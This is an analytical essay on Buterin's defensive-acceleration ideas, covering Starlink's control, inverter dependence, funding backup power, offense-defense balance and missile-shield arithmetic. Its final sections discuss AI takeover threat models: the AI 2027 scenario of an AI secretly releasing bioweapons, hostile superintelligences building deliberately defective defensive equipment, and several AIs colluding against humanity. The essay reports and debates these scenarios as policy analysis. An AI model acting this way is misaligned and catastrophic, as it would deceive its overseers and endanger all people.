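In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry began limiting Starlink service in Ukraine to registered terminals, because Russian troops had been using unauthorized ones. Russian users abruptly lost their connections. A contributor to the blog Samizdata was struck by "the sheer power of one man for good or ill" (*The impact of Starlink*, 2026). The cutoff helped Ukraine, but the same method could disconnect anyone. According to Chatham House, when Israel cut off communications in Gaza in October 2023, Musk announced that Starlink would support internationally recognized aid organizations. That may well have been a good decision, but d/acc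 is meant to spare people from relying on such decisions.

### Equipment, control and manufacture

"Decentralized" can mean that a system's equipment is in many places, that many people control it, or that many factories can make the equipment. Starlink is decentralized only in the first sense. It has thousands of satellites and millions of terminals, so losing any one of them has little effect. But SpaceX alone controls the network and builds the satellites and terminals, and it has to replace each satellite after about five years.

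Home solar with a battery gives a household more control than a satellite service does, because the household usually decides when to use its power and doesn't need a company to keep anything in orbit. The weak point is the inverter, which converts the panels' current into the kind that appliances use. Many inverters connect to their manufacturer over the internet. Reuters reported in 2025 that inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China in November 2024, during a dispute between two suppliers. Owners who want independence need an inverter that works without the manufacturer's servers.

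Manufacturing is much more concentrated. In 2022 the IEA estimated that China had more than 80% of world capacity at every main stage of making solar panels, and China also makes at least three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Panels already on roofs would keep working during a blockade, but their owners would eventually need new batteries and inverters, perhaps after 10 to 15 years. This dependence is far milder than a diesel generator's need for regular fuel deliveries, and it gives a country time to find another supplier, provided it bought its equipment before the blockade.

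Ukraine bought much of its equipment during the war, which was possible because its western borders stayed open. The government simplified import procedures for small generating equipment and extended tax exemptions for energy-related imports. Ukraine is a good test of whether dispersed infrastructure survives bombing, but it provides little evidence about whether people can live without long supply chains, because much of its resilience depended on them.

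Buterin had drawn a similar distinction for computer networks in a 2017 blog post, *The Meaning of Decentralization*. Architectural decentralization concerns how many physical computers a system has and how many can fail before it stops, while political decentralization concerns how many people or organizations control them. In these terms, Starlink is architecturally decentralized and politically centralized. He also described logical decentralization, which depends on whether both halves of a system would keep working if it were cut in two. Ukraine's prewar power grid would have done badly on this test, because its designers had not prepared it to run as separate islands for long periods.

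Buterin's 2017 post has no separate category for manufacturing, but it does describe the danger of relying on one manufacturer. In his example, one company makes most of a blockchain's hardware, and someone bribes or forces that company to add a hidden way to shut the hardware down. The case of the disabled inverters closely resembles this example.

It is a little odd, then, that Buterin later chose Starlink as his model. Blockchain Commons observed that his test for "sanctuary technologies" is whether they withstand pressure, whatever their architecture. Starlink passes that test against Russian missiles but not against SpaceX itself. *Vitalik Buterin defends Ethereum’s neutrality amid calls for political engagement* reported that when critics raised Musk's ownership in March 2026, Buterin replied that the answer was "being pro ten more orgs building their own Starlink-like systems". He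 wanted these alternatives to be open-source and interoperable if possible.

Ten satellite networks with different owners would be much safer than one, provided that customers could switch between them without buying a new dish. But each network costs billions of dollars, and somebody would have to pay for it even though most of its capacity would be redundant as long as the others worked.

### Paying for spare capacity

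Buterin told 80,000 Hours that funding was one of the two main objections he had heard to d/acc. He asked whether the world has room for "should" when capitalists want money and governments are "penny-pinching" and focused on the next election. The objection concerns d/acc as a whole, but it applies especially well to backup power, which owners pay for every year and may never need.

The DTEK batteries give a rough idea of what backup power costs. They cost €125 million for 400 MWh, or about €310 per kilowatt-hour of storage. That is about €210 for each of the 600,000 homes, for two hours. Keeping a home at the same 333 watts through a 17-hour blackout would take about €1,800 of batteries at that price, and household systems usually cost more per unit. Filling the whole 7 GW shortfall for 17 hours would cost about €37 billion, more than 20 times what the Ukraine Energy Support Fund, the main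 pool of donor money for repairs, had raised by early 2026. The batteries would also need recharging in the other seven hours, when the grid has no spare power. Backup power for everything is therefore unaffordable, but essential services can be covered. At the same price, 30 kWh of storage, as in the Zhytomyr hospital's batteries, comes to less than €10,000.

People may not buy a backup battery even when its total benefit exceeds its price. Suppose a battery costs €1,800 and has a 10% chance of being needed in a long blackout during its life. In that blackout it would save its buyer €12,000 and the neighbors €8,000, because they could charge their phones and keep medicine cold. The expected benefit is €2,000, which is more than the price, but the buyer's share is only €1,200, so the buyer has no financial reason to get one. A government could pay the €600 difference, but voters would notice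 that cost immediately, for a blackout that might never happen.

Regulators can get around some of this. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, is considering whether to treat spending on resilience as a normal expense that network companies can recover from their customers. Building resilience in from the start is also cheaper than adding it later. The IEA reports that strengthening a wind farm adds about 5% to its cost but halves the probability of cyclone damage.

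Buterin's own answer is better funding for public goods. In his 2025 essay, he conceded that removing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", since a company can't easily charge for something it doesn't control. His latest proposal is "deep funding". Jurors answer a small random sample of narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models estimate the answers to all the other questions, and the models that best match the jurors' answers determine how to divide the money.

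Deep funding could work well for designs that anyone may copy, such as open-source software for an inverter that doesn't depend on its manufacturer. Such software would address the control problem fairly directly. Deep funding is much less useful for hardware, because every village needs its own battery. It also divides money that somebody has already supplied, while the objection is mainly that nobody will supply enough. In Ukraine the money came from foreign donors, the state, private companies and households. Some households earned their money back by selling their solar power at a guaranteed price.

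In the same interview, Buterin admitted that when he recommends something in a blog post, many people in the Ethereum community describe whatever they were already doing as part of his vision. The result, he said, is perhaps 10% change and "90% re-narrativising existing behaviour". He thought good ideas need "teeth", in the hands of people who care about the goal, but added that any ideology has this relabelling problem.

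Solar power would be easy to relabel as d/acc, since people install it mainly to save money and would do so even if d/acc didn't exist. Most of these systems also shut down when the grid does. A developer could call a field of panels "resilient infrastructure" without having added any resilience, and d/acc has no rule that would exclude it. A simple rule would be to count only systems that still work when disconnected from the grid.

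## Whether physical resilience favors defense, and whether it helps against AI

Buterin thought that tools for living without long supply chains carry little risk of helping an attacker. Testing that claim requires a definition of helping one side, and the usual one comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another country's army and take its land than to defend one's own, and that defense has the advantage when the opposite is true. He also expressed this "offense-defense balance" as whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its neighbor spends on forces that could attack.

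Jervis separately asked whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a country can arm for protection without frightening its neighbors, though often they can't tell the difference. Anti-aircraft missiles cannot seize land, but in 1973 Egypt used them to cover its troops as they crossed the Suez Canal and attacked Israeli positions.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues against d/acc by measuring the balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. Suppose a country on the plains has to spend three times as much to invade its mountainous neighbor as the neighbor spends to stop it. The ratio is 3, which favors defense. But if the neighbor invades the plains, it spends only a sixth of what the defender must, so the ratio is 1/6. Because the product of the two ratios, 1/2, is below 1, both countries get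 more for their money by attacking. The ratio is different for every attacker, target and aim, and a wall that helps in one conflict may do harm in another.

This argument is partly against a position that Buterin doesn't hold, since he conceded that the labels are imprecise and change over time. But it shows that asking whether an object can hurt anyone is too simple a test, because a harmless object can still make an attack easier.

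### Batteries, satellite links and shelters

Stored food and local power clearly favor defense at the scale of a household or village. A town can't use its stored food to attack anyone, and stocking up doesn't force its neighbors to spend more on their own protection.

Resilience less clearly favors defense when a whole country has it. Governments that plan a war have good reason to want independence from imports, because it protects them from blockades and sanctions. Germany's Four Year Plan of 1936 promoted domestic production of fuel and rubber so that the economy would be ready for war within four years. Such self-sufficiency makes aggression easier, and it is probably the most serious exception to Buterin's claim, since he recommends self-sufficiency. The exception matters less for the version he prefers, because solar roofs in villages supply very little of the steel, fuel and shells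 that an army needs. Countries that can survive without trade but still profit from it also have something to lose by going to war.

Starlink fits the description "low risk" much less well. Ukraine has used it to steer explosive boats in attacks on Russian ships. The damage to the Black Sea Fleet, Buterin's example of effective military technology, therefore depended partly on Starlink, his example of resilient infrastructure. In 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never intended Starlink as a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use with drones. But SpaceX can impose such limits only because it controls the whole network, and a decentralized version would give up that control. It is wrong to call Starlink low risk, even though it has probably helped the defender more in Ukraine.

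Civil defense can look like preparation to fight a nuclear war, even though shelters, evacuation plans and food stores seem purely protective. Nuclear deterrence works by leaving each side's population exposed to retaliation, so critics during the Cold War argued that a government that could shelter its people might regard a first strike as survivable. In the 1970s some American hawks took the Soviet shelter program as a sign that Moscow believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. In the 1980s opponents of the Reagan administration's evacuation plans made much the same charge against Washington.

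The mechanism is real, but its effect was probably small. A 1978 CIA study concluded that the Soviet program would not embolden the country's leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, partly because they could not be confident it would work. Stored food should worry a rival even less than shelters, since it protects nobody from the explosions. How threatening shelters look depends mostly on what missiles their owner has. Switzerland built shelter places for nearly its whole population and alarmed no one, because it had no nuclear weapons.

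### Missile shields

Buterin included "iron domes" and other anti-missile hardware in macro physical defense, though he ranked them below infrastructure. Iron Dome is the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets. If an interceptor hits its target 80% of the time, and the defender fires two at each incoming warhead, an average of 4% of warheads get through (0.2 × 0.2), assuming the two interceptors succeed or fail independently.

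The word "independently" matters a lot here. Interceptors of the same design share sensors and software, and a trick that fools one will often fool the next. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases something defeats every interceptor aimed at a warhead, and that the 80% figure holds in the rest:

| Interceptors per warhead | Fired at 100 warheads | Get through if failures are independent | Get through with 10% shared failure |
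|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 28 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.16 | 10.1 |

With shared failures, at least 10 of 100 warheads get through no matter how many interceptors the defender buys. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the warheads carry. Ten nuclear warheads could destroy 10 cities. But if the warheads are conventional, stopping nearly 90 of them saves many buildings and lives, which is why air defense has been so valuable to Ukraine's power system.

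Decoys are the best-known cause of shared failure. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases. The engines burn for about three minutes, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and it then falls through the atmosphere in about half a minute. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon can travel alongside a warhead for the whole middle phase. If each of 100 warheads comes with nine balloons that sensors can't tell from it, the defender has 1,000 targets and needs 2,000 interceptors to fire two at each, while the main US system has 44.

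Air drag strips the balloons away near the end of the flight, but by then so little time remains that each battery can protect only a small area. The remaining option is to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it has released anything. Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* says this is the most efficient way to defend a wide area, but that the defender has only three to five minutes after launch. To hit missiles launched from deep inside a large country, the interceptors must already be in orbit. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to reach the missile in time.

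The United States is now trying to build such a system. An executive order of January 2025 began the program, soon renamed Golden Dome, and called for large numbers of interceptors in space. Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) presents the supporters' case and compares the program with Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, which planned several layers of interceptors to give the defender more than one shot. Layers reduce the risk that a single weakness defeats every interceptor, because a decoy that fools an interceptor in space doesn't protect a missile that is still climbing. But the argument holds only if the orbital layer works and is affordable.

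Most independent physicists who have studied the question doubt this. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025) estimates that countering a quick salvo of just ten solid-fuel missiles like North Korea's would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. The society also found that the existing system, which attacks warheads as they coast through space, can't be relied on for the next 15 years to stop more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. That report adds that Iron Dome's record of stopping 80% to 90% of short-range rockets is no evidence that Golden Dome would succeed. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed a similar 2022 finding by the society, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic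 ICBM threats* (2022).

Cost estimates for Golden Dome vary widely because they assume different shields. President Trump put the price at $175 billion in May 2025. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute later estimated the cost of the whole program at $252 billion to $3.6 trillion. Golden Dome is a bad bargain by Jervis's dollar test, since a rival can respond with more missiles and balloons for far less money. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, conclude that Russia and China could easily circumvent the interceptors, and that building them would encourage destabilizing responses.

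Those responses follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose country B has 400 warheads, and country A has a shield of 80 interceptors, enough to fire two at each of 40 warheads. If B launches everything, about 362 warheads arrive, so the shield makes hardly any difference. But if A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's force, B can retaliate with only 40 warheads, and the shield stops all but one or two. The shield is therefore much more useful to A when A strikes first than when B does. B will build more warheads if it thinks a first strike by A is possible, even if it doesn't believe A is planning one.

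Resilient infrastructure looks much better than missile shields here. A stock of food in country A adds little to A's ability to strike first, and country B doesn't have to spend anything to offset it. The sums under discussion for Golden Dome also support Buterin's description of resilient infrastructure as "underrated", because missile shields clearly get plenty of attention.

### Whether one defense can make up for another

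In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised a broader objection to d/acc from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai argued that AI will speed up research of every kind, and that even one line of research that strongly favors attackers could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Buterin replied that one offense-favoring domain is not fatal by itself, because "defence-dominant domains can compensate for offence-dominant domains". He pointed out that cannons made castles obsolete, but it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago.

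A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* did not see how good computer security could compensate for vulnerability to a plague, since it does nothing to stop one. The commenter also asked why Buterin called the balance between offense and defense in physical war unclear, since it hugely favors offense today if nuclear weapons are counted.

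Whether strong defenses in some areas can compensate for a weak one depends on how the attack works. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success through hacking, 10% through persuasion and 90% through disease. If any one of these is enough, the attacker picks disease, and the stronger defenses against hacking and persuasion don't help. If the plan requires all three, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Buterin's own example is of the second kind, since fixing computer security would rule out every AI disaster that requires hacking. Physical resilience can also compensate by reducing the harm after an attack has succeeded. Food reserves could prevent some of the hunger that follows a nuclear attack, even though they would not stop any warheads.

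The commenter's argument about nuclear weapons is stronger than Buterin's. Buterin's answer is defensible for conventional war, where new technology is returning the advantage to defenders after decades of offensive dominance, according to an article from the US National Defense University's publisher (NDU Press, 2021). But no country can protect itself against a large nuclear attack. Jervis accepted this, but still thought the result resembled a world in which defense has the advantage, since an attacker can expect to suffer the same destruction in return. That may explain why nuclear powers have avoided war with each other, but it does little to support d/acc, because it leaves everyone's safety dependent on the judgment of a few leaders, which is the arrangement Buterin wants technology to replace.

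Buterin also told Wiblin that the final state of technology might favor defenders somewhat, while the transition to it is rocky. The transition could be all that matters. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that an AI would need an offensive advantage only long enough to seize power permanently. A defense that arrived five years later would be too late to help.

### A hostile superintelligence

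Resilient infrastructure helps people survive dangers that eventually end, such as a storm, a blockade or even a nuclear war. A hostile superintelligent AI would still be a threat when the food ran out. Buterin made much the same point in 2023, when he wrote that other catastrophes would leave "many islands of civilization" to rebuild, but that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors and "even Mars may not be safe". His 2025 essay did not include food, power or shelter among its defenses against an AI that used hacking, an engineered plague or persuasion.

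The other problem is that physical infrastructure takes a long time to build, and it is about the slowest item on Buterin's list. He wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that his program would be fine if the world had fifty years, but AI might match people in three years and reach superintelligence three years after that. Counting from January 2025, superintelligence would arrive around the start of 2031. If a country fitted 3% of its homes with solar panels and batteries each year, it would cover 18% of them in six years and need more than three decades to cover them all.

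He responded with two policies. One was legal liability for harm caused by AI, mainly for the people who use it, but also for those who offer or build it. He also suggested making owners pay if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic damage. This suggestion is the most relevant to infrastructure, because it would give an electricity company a direct reason to make its control systems hard to hijack. But he admitted that liability does not cover militaries, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster. It also does not deter people who expect to die in the disaster or to be in power after it.

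If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so no government could keep its own running while switching off a rival's. This is a clever way to limit favoritism, but it still gives three institutions a lot of power.

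Buterin thought that a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. That is plausible for vaccines and software, but less so for equipment that must be manufactured and installed on every roof. Even at war, Ukraine took about four years to add 1.5 GW of rooftop solar.

### The exchange over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes such a takeover in detail. In its bad ending, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them all at once. Drones kill the survivors, including "preppers in bunkers", so stocked shelters, which the scenario mentions only in passing, don't save their occupants.

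*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly as they are. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. New manufacturing methods would also let people make such equipment locally, without global supply chains. His most direct answer to the problem of slow infrastructure is that the same AI that makes the danger urgent would also speed up construction.

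Buterin argued that an AI already in a strong position may prefer not to attempt an attack that has a high chance of even partly failing. He didn't claim that people would win easily. The defenses would work only if the leading AI could not hack them all, people still wanted to defend themselves, and local authorities outside that AI's control ran physical security, including protection against drones. He still favored slowing down superintelligence, and he admitted that his case is stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

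In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that a rival with a friendly AI could foil any particular plan of attack, that longer timelines leave more room for defense, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he expected too much power to be concentrated in one place by then. He thought that even a six-month lead would probably be decisive, and that any company that worked to make its AI trustworthy would fall more than three months behind. If every superintelligence is hostile, the attacker makes the defensive equipment and can secretly make it defective. The researcher Abram Demski raised the same objection, and Lukas Finnveden added that several hostile AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

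Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, was more hopeful. He pointed out that a takeover would also require years of physical construction, so a six-month lag seems much less serious. He also suggested that a company could ask human experts for the best defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's, since it would be suspicious if the AI had left out a good idea. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such an omission. He said that companies already neglect reforms that outsiders recommend without anyone concluding that the companies are evil.

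The disagreement is mostly about whether a trustworthy AI will exist close to the frontier. Buterin's picture is reasonable if one does, but otherwise it is hard to see how his defenses would get built. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a simpler objection, asking why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody built one that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. The history of backup power gives him some support, since people rarely pay for protection until they have suffered without it.

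Kokotajlo also disagreed with Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. He noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because body armor for everybody is not feasible. For superintelligence, he thought it essential that the most powerful systems be trustworthy. Physical resilience seems to be a good example of armor that works against ordinary threats but fails against superintelligence.

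This exchange left out one advantage of simple equipment. An AI cannot sabotage the design of a hand pump or battery installed before the AI existed. The advantage disappears if the equipment takes instructions over the internet, as many inverters do.

AI also poses many dangers well short of extinction. Criminals or hostile governments could use it to attack power grids, water systems or ports, and a race to build it could lead to an ordinary war. An attacker who threatens a blackout has less leverage over a city whose hospitals and water pumps can run for two weeks without the grid. People can also do this sort of damage without AI. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within six hours by driving to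 the substations and closing the switches by hand.
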